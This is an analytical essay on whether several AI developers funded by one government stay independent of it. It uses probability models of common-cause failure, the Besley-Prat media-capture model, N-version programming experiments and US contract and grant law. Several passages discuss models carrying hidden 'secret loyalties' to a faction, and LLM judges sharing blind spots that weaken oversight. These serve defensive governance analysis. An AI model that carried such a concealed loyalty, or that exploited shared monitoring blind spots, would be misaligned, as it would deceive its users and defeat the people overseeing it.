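# Whether many AI developers funded by one government are independent of it

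## The argument for spreading the work, and the objection to it

In government-backed work on artificial intelligence (AI), a performer is a laboratory, company or university that does research or development under a government contract, grant or agreement, and the funder is the government body that pays. Several agencies may pay for one programme, but if they all answer to the same president, the executive branch is in effect one funder, because the president can instruct every agency in it.

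A government that wants the most capable AI systems can gather researchers and computing into one centralised project, which does all the pre-training (the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data). Or it can run a programme with many performers, each of which trains its own models and keeps its own staff and managers. The two approaches differ in how many organisations train leading models, not in how strictly the government regulates them, so five developers that each need official approval for a large training run still count as five projects.

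Supporters of spreading the work among many developers expect it to stop any one group from controlling the result. Critics worry that a dozen contractors funded by the same government may, under pressure, behave like a single contractor.

### Why several projects might be safer than one

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the case for having several projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson mainly worry about concentration of power, which at the extreme could let a small group seize permanent control of the United States.

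Part of their case is that a competing developer has the expertise to recognise malpractice in another project and an incentive to expose it. The most important example is a secret loyalty, in which a developer builds a model that appears to be an ordinary product but serves one person or faction. Few people outside the industry could detect this, so a country with only one project would have few people able to catch it. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best systems instead of keeping them, so the rest of society is less far behind the leading developer.

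Forethought also expects AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, but officials have limited attention ("there's only one President"), so fewer projects would mean closer integration with each. A single project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the state would become less independent of each other. With several projects, there would be more separate centres of power.

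A designer could try to build equivalent protections into a single project, for instance by limiting its legal powers or letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought considers these protections less robust because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a later government could reverse them.

Several projects might race one another and neglect safety, and they might be harder to protect from theft. The note calls the overall balance "very unclear", and its best guess is that centralising would probably do net harm. It also holds that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. It lists defence contracting as one way for a government to be heavily involved without creating a single project, an arrangement very close to the many-performer programme.

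Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar returned to the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers coups by government leaders as well as by the heads of AI companies. They recommend that developers share their most advanced systems with several outside parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. That way, if one supplier's model has a hidden loyalty, the armed forces still have other models that lack it. But this protection depends on the providers being independent, and buying from several does not guarantee that.

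### The shared lever

These benefits depend on the performers not sharing a lever, meaning any means by which the funder can change what a performer does. Money is the obvious lever, and secrecy rules are another, since they govern what a performer's staff may tell outsiders. The funder may also be able to issue compulsory orders under laws such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president require firms to fill certain government orders before those of other customers. The funder can also exclude a company from government business or affect its access to the computing it uses to train models.

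Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. If a hospital keeps its three backup generators in the same basement, for example, one flood can disable them all. Common-mode capture is the political counterpart, in which one faction gains control of several developers at once because the same means of control works on all of them.

The objection weakens some of the reasons above more than others. A developer has a strong motive to expose a rival's malpractice, because doing so may win it the rival's customers. But if the government funding the work is responsible, a developer that exposed the malpractice would be accusing its own customer, and if the government has asked every developer for the same thing, every potential witness has also taken part. Spreading the work therefore seems to protect better against a rogue company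 than against a rogue government.

The point about the president's attention holds for close supervision, since no president could follow the daily decisions of twelve companies as closely as those of one. It applies less to a directive, an instruction from the centre of government that reaches several performers at once, because sending it to twelve recipients takes hardly more effort than sending it to one. Attention becomes scarce again afterwards, when officials have to find out whether twelve managements have complied, and a reluctant performer may be able to exploit that.

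Forethought comes close to this objection when it lists ways its best guess could be wrong. It notes that good versions of one project and of several are "probably correlated", because both depend on the US government doing its job well. Some of its remedies for the drawbacks of multiple projects would add to this shared dependence. It suggests that the government might mandate strong information security for all of them, or that training any significantly more capable AI might require a central body's approval. There may be good reasons for both measures, but each would give officials power over every developer at once.

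A government's leverage over the developers it funds may not be enough to control them. A developer with other income can lose a contract and carry on, and a court may block an order. Using that leverage may also lose the government something it needs, such as the cooperation of scarce engineers. How far these obstacles protect developers in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how independence is defined.

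### Three meanings of "independent"

A developer is technically independent if it can reach and report its own findings, including that another developer is wrong. It can be technically independent even if it depends entirely on the government for money. A department that pays two laboratories to check each other's designs may want them to report their disagreements, because the department will suffer if a design fails.

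If a developer refuses to do what the government asks, the government loses the capability only if every other developer able to do the work also refuses. Adding developers can therefore weaken this protection, since each new one gives the government another place to take the work. A single refusal may still delay the work or leave the government with a worse product.

By contrast, one performer can be enough to expose misconduct by making it known to courts, Congress or the public, so having more performers should help. It helps less if they tend to stay silent together, in which case a dozen may be only as useful as two or three fully independent ones (their effective number). It does not help at all if none of them knows enough of the plan to recognise the misconduct.

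A performer may have one of these and lack another. A laboratory might criticise its rivals' work freely for decades and never turn down an assignment, so open criticism among funded laboratories is weak evidence that they would refuse an improper order. A company might publicly refuse a request, only for a competitor to accept the same terms. Spreading the work may still have achieved something in that case, because the refusal exposed the request.

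### Who pays AI developers now

The leading American AI companies do not depend on federal contracts the way a missile manufacturer does. In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks as well as producing text. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025), and the total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised all its options. The contracts ran for two years, according to Bowden's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (2025), so no company could expect more than about $100 million a year on average.

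Even then, the sums were small compared with private money. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI had just reported revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year. The company had also raised $40 billion from investors that March. Its award could have added about 1% to its revenue.

Anthropic's growth since then has made the comparison more lopsided. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Its regulatory filing put its run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, at about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). At that pace, Anthropic earns more in a day than the Pentagon's two-year ceiling. It had also raised a total of $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files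 Its S-1*).

Government agency contracts of all kinds bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure postdates the company's dispute with the Pentagon, so it may understate what a developer on good terms with Washington could earn, though the 2025 ceilings suggest that the difference would be modest. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that official attitudes could affect its relationships with commercial customers and partners. Such warnings are routine, and this one does not prove that any customer left, but it describes how a government that supplies under 1% of a company's revenue could put a larger share at risk.

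| Company | Federal or government money | Revenue for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | Pentagon award of up to $200 million over two years | $10 billion a year |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Under 1% of annual revenue from government agencies | About $81 billion a year |
| SpaceX, including xAI, 2025 | About one-fifth of revenue from US agencies | About $18.7 billion |

The exception is xAI, because it now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. US government agencies accounted for a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of roughly $18.7 billion, or about $3.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Those figures include the past results of xAI and the social network X. Most of the government money probably pays for rockets and satellites. The unit that contains xAI and X had revenue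 of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Even if the government were the unit's only customer, four such quarters would fall short of the federal total. But this gives xAI limited protection, because an official who wanted something from the AI developer could put pressure on the launch business. SpaceX's own filing describes strong relationships with government agencies as critical to the company, as Deccan Chronicle reported.

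So the government has little direct financial leverage over most of these developers today. It would have more if a programme paid for most of their most advanced work, and we can't tell from the present figures how the developers would behave then. The figures also leave out computing. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. A government that could direct Anthropic's suppliers would have much more leverage over the company than any Pentagon contract provides.

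### The Genesis Mission

An arrangement close to the proposal already exists. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, in part by sharing government data sets with universities and companies. On 18 December representatives of 24 technology companies met the energy secretary, Chris Wright, and other officials at the White House. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that the companies signed memorandums of understanding at the end of the meeting.

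*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, the same four developers that won the Pentagon awards. The Department of Energy runs the programme, and its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs it. The developers remain separate companies with their own models and customers. This is broadly the many-performer design, with a single government counterpart for all of them.

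A memorandum of understanding is a much looser tie than the proposal would need. It normally records an intention to cooperate and does not commit either side to spend money. Some signatories already had active projects with the department or its national laboratories, while others had only expressed interest in response to a public request for information. The stated aims are scientific discovery, national security and energy, not building AGI. A company's signature is therefore little evidence of whether it would resist an order it disliked.

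The members include AI developers, companies that design AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq) and companies that rent out computing, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The department thus has agreements with both the developers and the firms that supply the chips and data centres they use to train and run their models. It has promised that anything made for the programme will be "architecture-agnostic", which should limit dependence on any one maker's hardware but would not protect a developer if the government pressured several suppliers at once.

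### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No government has yet run a large AGI programme with many developers, so the evidence on how independent they would be is indirect. Researchers can use probability models to calculate how much protection a given number of developers would offer, but they must first estimate how strongly the developers' failures are correlated, and experiments on separately built systems give only a rough guide to that. Statutes, contracts and court rulings determine what officials may lawfully demand, but they don't establish whether a president would make a particular demand or whether a company with a good legal case would risk going to court.

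One has to look at cases to see how organisations behave under pressure. The histories of weapons laboratories and communications companies cover decades and include requests that stayed secret for years, but the cases are few and the technology was different. Universities, law firms, charities and news media provide many more government-dependent organisations to compare, but most of them make nothing the state urgently needs, so they may have less bargaining power than an AI developer.

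The 2026 conflicts between Washington and AI companies involve the firms and technology relevant to this question. But those firms have very large private incomes, so if they resisted, it would not prove that developers living mainly on federal money would do the same. It would be more worrying if they yielded. Measurements of shared computing can show which developers would be in trouble if a given supplier cut them off, but not whether a government could get the supplier to do it.

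## Probability models and experiments on separate bodies failing together

Engineers have for decades studied common-mode failure, in which several components fail from the same cause. Their models also apply, with some care, to AI developers that share a funder. In these models, a fairly small shared cause can cancel most of the benefit of having more than one component.

### A shared cause in redundant equipment

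In the simplest of these models, the beta-factor model, a fraction β (beta) of each unit's failures comes from shared causes, such as a flood, that make all the units fail together. The rest come from the unit's own faults and affect only that unit.

Suppose a plant has five units, each with a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year, and β is 0.2. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each unit fails from its own faults with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that all five do so in the same year is 0.08⁵, or about three in a million. So all five fail together in about 2% of years, almost always because of the shared cause. If the units failed independently, the figure would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which is 2,000 times smaller.

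Adding units soon stops helping. A second unit cuts the chance of total failure from about 10% to 2.6%, and a third cuts it to just over 2%. The chance then stays at about 2%, whether the plant has five units or fifty. To reduce it further, the designer has to address the shared cause.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the common share from records of real failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory makes for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The estimates use a more detailed relative of the beta-factor model that gives the fraction of failure events that disable one unit, two units and so on. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of events disabled two pumps at once. In a plant with a pair of pumps, the common share of each pump's failures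 would then be about 2%, because a joint event counts as a failure of each pump. The 20% in the example is far higher and only illustrates the arithmetic.

The share also depends on the cause. For the same pumps, it rises from 1.1% to about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature. An estimate for performers would probably vary by lever in a similar way, since cancelling a contract affects one performer while a new secrecy rule could bind all of them. A single figure for AI developers' independence would average over levers that affect very different numbers of them.

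Ma and colleagues also discuss digital control systems, where one failure can disable many pieces of working equipment. They recommend that analysts include this dependency explicitly in their model of the plant rather than treat it as a statistical tendency for equipment to fail together. A common funder is more like the control system than like a batch of faulty pumps. The line of command from the president to the agencies is already known, but analysts would have to estimate how often a president would misuse it and how many performers would comply.

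### How many independent performers a group is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent measurements a set of correlated ones is worth. Applied to performers, it gives their effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of performers and r is the average correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, one performer's behaviour gives no information about another's, and if r is 1, they always do the same thing. Five performers with r = 0.5 have an effective number of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even a thousand performers have an effective number slightly below 2.

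| Correlation (r) | Five performers are worth | Twelve performers are worth | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from averaging. If five people independently estimate the weight of a parcel, their errors partly cancel, and the average is steadier than any one estimate. If they all use the same badly adjusted scale, much of the error remains no matter how many people there are. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an average as steady as the one from the shared scale.

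The effective number is therefore a rough guide to political protection, where the worry is often that every performer will give way at once. The five units in the plant have a pairwise correlation of about 0.19, so by the formula they are equivalent to about 2.9 independent units. That many independent units would all fail together only about 0.1% of the time, but these five do so 2% of the time. Someone who relied on the effective number alone would underestimate the chance of total failure roughly fifteenfold.

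### More performers help exposure and weaken refusal

Suppose a government makes an improper request to five performers, and each resists with probability 0.5, regardless of what the others do. If resisting means exposing the request, the chance that at least one performer exposes it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

If resisting means refusing the work, the work stops only if all five performers refuse, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. With a single performer it would be 50%. Moving from one performer to five therefore makes exposure almost certain but leaves refusal very unlikely to stop the work, even though each performer is as likely to resist as before.

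If there is also a 30% chance that the government issues an order silencing everyone, exposure is possible only in the remaining 70% of cases. Its probability therefore falls to 0.7 × 96.9%, or 67.8%, and adding more performers cannot raise it above 70%.

| Performers | At least one exposes the request | The same, with a 30% chance of a silencing order | All refuse the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 50% |
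| 2 | 75% | 52.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 67.8% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 69.98% | 0.02% |

In this example, increasing the number of performers from five to twelve raises the chance of exposure by about two percentage points, while cutting the chance of a silencing order from 30% to 15% raises it by more than fourteen. Once a programme has a handful of performers, restricting the government's power to silence them raises the chance of exposure more than recruiting others does.

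If only two of the five could build what the government wants, the chance that both refuse is 25%. A very demanding request is therefore more likely to be blocked than a routine one that any competent laboratory could fulfil.

Correlation between performers' decisions makes exposure less likely but can make it more likely that all of them refuse. Suppose each of the five performers has a 50% chance of resisting. Half the time they all adopt the same position, and the rest of the time they decide separately, so the correlation between any two is 0.5. Compared with fully independent decisions, the chance that at least one exposes the request falls from 96.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that all refuse rises from 3.1% to 26.6%. An industry-wide pledge or a strong professional norm might produce this kind of correlation. Government leverage would not, because it pushes every performer towards compliance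 and so lowers the 50% chance of resistance.

### What it costs to buy everyone's silence

These calculations assume that each performer has a fixed chance of resisting, but the reward for speaking out may depend on who else has stayed silent. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models this for the news media and gives one of the better arguments for having many performers.

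In their model, voters can't yet tell whether the politician in office is good or bad. If the politician is bad, several media outlets may obtain proof. An outlet that publishes the proof wins a share of the audience, and the whole audience is worth *a*. In return for silence, the politician can offer each outlet a cash bribe, as in the records from Peru in the 1990s, or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. Delivering a benefit worth $1 to an outlet costs the politician τ (tau) dollars. This transaction cost is high where the law or the pattern of ownership makes favours hard to deliver. Staying in office is worth R to the politician.

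One published report is enough to inform all the voters, so the politician gains nothing unless every outlet that holds the proof is silenced. An outlet that expects the others to keep quiet will accept no less than *a*, because it could publish alone and take the whole audience. It will not settle for *a*/n, the revenue each of the n outlets would earn if they all published. The total cost to the politician is therefore n × τ × *a*, which is worth paying only if it does not exceed R.

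Suppose the audience is worth $10 million, staying in office is worth $45 million to the politician, and τ is 1. Silencing four outlets costs $40 million, which the politician will pay. A fifth outlet raises the cost to $50 million, so the politician pays nothing and all five publish. If τ were 2, three outlets would be enough to keep the press free.

For performers, *a* is what a developer would gain by being the only one to reveal misconduct, mainly customers and reputation. A company with a large private market could gain a lot, but one that depends on government contracts has fewer customers to win, so its *a* is low. Its τ is also low, because the government can reward it cheaply and legally by extending its contract. In this model, a programme that paid for most of the developers' advanced work would make each of them cheaper to silence, which could offset the benefit of having more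 of them.

Besley and Prat compared their predictions with data from 88 countries. In countries where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where a few newspapers dominated the market, the figures were 10.8 and 5.3 years. Corruption was also worse in both groups of countries. They call this evidence crude and draw no causal conclusion from it, since a long-serving autocrat may well have taken over the newspapers after coming to power.

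In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and a few invest heavily while many invest little. The politician has to silence only the outlets that found the proof, so the targets are the few that invested heavily. A programme with twelve performers might likewise have only three with enough access to recognise misconduct, and the price of silence would then depend on those three.

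Another extension makes a lack of scandals hard to interpret. A country may have no scandals because a very independent press deters politicians from misbehaving, or because a very pliable one doesn't report their misconduct. Ten years without a scandal in a government AI programme would likewise be compatible with either good conduct or successful capture.

Besley and Prat also consider a government that can't pay anyone but can offer exclusive interviews at no cost. More outlets still make capture harder, because an interview shared with twenty rivals is worth little, while being the only outlet to publish a scandal is worth as much as before. So a reward that is free to give can still become less effective as the number of outlets grows, provided that it loses value when more outlets share it.

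A compulsory order does not have this weakness. Besley and Prat model only inducements, but suppose the government instead issues one order forbidding disclosure, at a fixed cost of $20 million in legal work and political trouble, and the penalty for disobeying exceeds the $10 million that a performer could gain by speaking. Every performer then obeys, and the government gains by issuing the order because $20 million is less than the $45 million at stake. The order costs $20 million however many performers there are, whereas buying the silence of fifty would cost $500 million.

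Real orders also cost money for each recipient, because officials have to check that performers comply. If each check cost $500,000, the total would reach $45 million at fifty performers, and the order would not be worthwhile with any more. Far fewer than fifty companies can now train leading models. More performers might still help by making it more likely that one of them challenges the order in court, since a ruling against it could free them all.

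### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Developers can also fail together when nobody is pressuring them. They can catch one another's errors only if they don't all make the same ones. Software engineers have tested whether separate teams make the same errors.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most are wrong at the same time is tiny. In the 1980s, engineers used pairs of separately written programs in an Airbus control system and on Swedish railways.

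In 1986, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson published a large test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that would read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment, which left 27 versions. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily checked program.

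Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The experiment's statistical test implies that independent programs would have done so on about 126, roughly a tenth as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The pattern was even stronger for some pairs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and a particular Irvine program, written by a student on the other side of the country, failed on every one of them too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures in the whole experiment would have been less than one.

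Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct mathematically but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places, or that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

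The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

In the same data, no more than eight versions ever failed together, so on each test at least 19 of the 27 were right, and a majority vote of all 27 would never have been wrong. Using only two or three versions is riskier, because they may all contain the same fault. A government that wants laboratories to catch one another's errors can therefore gain a good deal from having several, but less than multiplying their individual error rates would suggest.

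### Mistakes that language models share

N-version programming was expensive because each extra version cost roughly as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write the versions cheaply. AI developers also use models to check other models' output. In both cases the benefit depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

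*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models, measuring how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. In another set of 349 models, chance agreement was about 13% and actual agreement about 42%.

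On the set of 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in a single model's accuracy went with an increase of more than five. A Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of any direct relationship between them. Company names can therefore be a poor guide to how independent models are.

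In a simulated job market, twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, an applicant would have had only a 0.3% chance of rejection by all twenty. Instead, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, which is about the rate expected from five or six independent employers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some applicants were a poor fit and good judges would agree about them. Using several models left far fewer applicants without an interview than having every employer use the same one.

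*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between models in a way that corrects for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A pair that did so on 91% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and would score 0.5 on the older measure that the paper builds on. The paper's version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

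Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it seemed to persist with a different model architecture. The causes remain unclear.

Both teams found that shared errors weaken checking. A model acting as judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge scored higher even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

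This matters for technical independence. If five performers each use their own best model to look for hidden loyalties in the others' systems, and those models share the same blind spots, five clean reports may be worth little more than one. The problem would be worst among the most capable developers, which a government would be most likely to fund. The two studies predate the leading models of 2026 and rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how often today's models would miss the same problems in an open-ended task such as an audit.

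### From equipment to institutions

The probability calculation for failures with a shared cause applies to organisations as well as pumps. The experiments also give a reason to distrust claims of independence based on separate offices and staff, since the Virginia and Irvine students worked separately and still made the same mistakes.

But missing a flaw is different from obeying an improper order. Two laboratories with nearly identical technical blind spots might respond to the same demand in opposite ways because one has a stubborn chief executive or more money. The correlations that Kim and Goel measured are therefore not an estimate of how AI developers would behave under political pressure.

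Equipment failures are also accidental, and Knight and Leveson generated their test cases at random. A faction trying to gain control would look for the method that worked on the most performers at once, so correlation measured in ordinary times could be much too low. But performers, unlike equipment, can warn one another or go to court together.

Above all, nobody has measured r for AI developers, so the 0.5 in the worked examples is an assumption. To measure it, researchers would need many cases in which a government made the same demand of several developers, and a reliable record of who complied. There have been few such cases, and the record may miss developers that complied in secret, while public refusals attract attention. Researchers would also have to estimate r separately for each lever, which leaves even fewer cases for each estimate.

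The chance that separate bodies will fail together is hard to measure even with far better data than exists for AI developers. American nuclear plants recorded 164 common-cause failures in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that the shortage is making estimates more difficult. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Independence among AI developers is even harder to test, because programmers can run a million tests but a government attempt to take control of several developers might happen only once.

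## Legal evidence on contracts, grants and secrecy

Federal law gives the government some powers it can use against one funded developer at a time and others it can use against all of them at once. A company that loses its funding can at least complain publicly, but if it holds government secrets, it may have to stay silent even after it gives up the money.

### Ending a contract, or not renewing it

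An agency can put pressure on a contractor by letting its contract run out. Companies generally have no right to government work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Procurement in Times of Fiscal* (2012). An agency may also cancel a competition after companies have spent money on their bids, and they generally can't recover that money unless they show that the agency acted in bad faith or unreasonably.

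Many contracts also let the government decide, before they end, whether to pay for more work. Some, like the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards, include options for further work. The government funds others in instalments. A contractor that has reached its funding limit may stop work or carry on "at risk", and the law firm King & Spalding warns contractors not to expect more money to follow. An official who wants a concession can therefore hold back the next instalment without cancelling the contract.

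Termination for convenience is more abrupt. Most federal procurement contracts contain a clause that lets the contracting officer end all or part of the work by written notice when that is "in the Government's interest". The Congressional Research Service's *The Government’s Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) traces this power to the end of the Civil War, when the government no longer needed everything it had ordered. The contractor must stop the terminated work at once. The government pays for work already done, with a reasonable profit, plus certain preparation and shutdown costs, but it does not owe the profit expected from the rest of the contract.

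Suppose a contractor has completed $100 million of work on a $500 million contract with a 10% profit margin. If the government terminated the contract for convenience, the contractor would receive roughly the $100 million plus its shutdown costs, but lose the $40 million of profit it expected on the remaining work. If it could prove bad faith, it might also recover the $40 million, but it would not get the contract back.

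Contractors rarely prove bad faith, because judges presume that officials act honestly and generally require clear and convincing evidence of intent to harm the contractor. One contractor won because the Navy had signed a maintenance contract knowing it could buy the same services more cheaply elsewhere, and then ordered nothing. Another won because the General Services Administration had taken away part of a construction job to get a better price. Those rulings restrict agencies that seek a better price elsewhere, but courts let an agency end a contract because it no longer wants the work.

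The First Amendment gives some contractors a better argument. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. A developer that lost its contract for exposing misconduct could rely on this case, but one that lost it for refusing an assignment would have a weaker claim, because customers ordinarily stop paying a supplier that won't do the work.

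The need to send separate notices has not prevented mass cancellations. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, reported ending 13,440 contracts worth about $61 billion through early January 2026, according to Haynes Boone's *Limitations on the Government's Right to Terminate Government Contracts for Convenience*. Journalists found errors in the office's earlier tallies, so the dollar figure is rough. Canceling a dozen AI contracts would require far fewer notices.

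Leading developers may be able to negotiate better terms than these. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of contract exempt from much of ordinary procurement law. A company the Pentagon badly wanted could ask for long notice periods or large cancellation payments.

### Conditions on the money

The government can also attach conditions to its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* (2026) lists four constitutional limits on grant conditions. The government must give clear notice of a condition, and the condition must relate to the federal interest in the programme. It must not be coercive or make recipients violate another part of the Constitution, such as its protection of free speech. Lower courts have held that agencies can generally impose only conditions that Congress has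 authorised.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that barred family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, or referring them for one, if the projects took certain government grants. The Court reasoned that the government was choosing what to pay for, and that clinics could still discuss abortion in separate projects with other money.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Because an organisation cannot hold one belief in its funded work and another elsewhere, this controlled what the groups said on their own time and with their own money. The Court struck down the requirement for American groups.

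Under these two cases, the government could probably restrict a laboratory's AI grant to, for example, protein design, but it probably could not require the laboratory's director to endorse the president's AI policy. This limit depends on what counts as part of the funded programme, which officials help to define. If the government paid for most of a developer's advanced research, much less of that research would clearly fall outside the programme.

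Both cases also concern speech, whereas many of the demands that would worry critics concern what a product does. A government that buys a model can normally specify its features. The limit on coercion may not help much either, because the Supreme Court has developed it mainly to protect state governments that depend on federal money, and a court may think that a company can decline the money.

### Rights in inventions and software

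Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, organizations can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a permanent free licence to use each invention or have a contractor use it on the government's behalf. In some circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, the agency that funded the work can also "march in" and make the owner license the invention to another company. No agency used that power in the law's first forty years.

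Under the Pentagon's standard contract clauses, the government's rights in software that is not an ordinary commercial product depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of it, it gets unlimited rights and can copy, alter or give away the code. If the company paid for all of it, the government's rights are much narrower. If both paid, the government can usually share the software with other contractors for government work. These clauses predate large language models, so a well-drafted contract would specify who controls a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

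These rights could undermine a developer's refusal. If a developer trains a model with public money and then declines to adapt it for some purpose, the government may be able to give the weights to a competitor that accepts, which would then have much of what it needed for the work. A developer that trains its models with private money and sells only access to them is in a stronger position to refuse.

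### Cancelled grants and the question of which court

Universities and non-profit laboratories often work under grants, which have their own termination rules. Since 2020, White House guidance has let agencies end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", as far as other laws allow. Most agencies have adopted this guidance, and the Education Department used this ground for mass cancellations in 2025.

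Recipients across the country sued in federal district courts under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions. The government replied that the suits were contract disputes. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, has no general power to issue injunctions, so it cannot simply order an agency to keep funding a project.

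The Supreme Court sided largely with the government in two emergency orders. In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, it let the cancellation of teacher-training grants stand while the case continued. In August, the justices split over medical research grants in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. Four would have sent the whole dispute to the claims court, and four would have kept it in the district court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, concluded that the district judge could review the agency's guidance on what it would no longer fund, but that anyone who wanted a terminated grant back probably had to go to the claims court.

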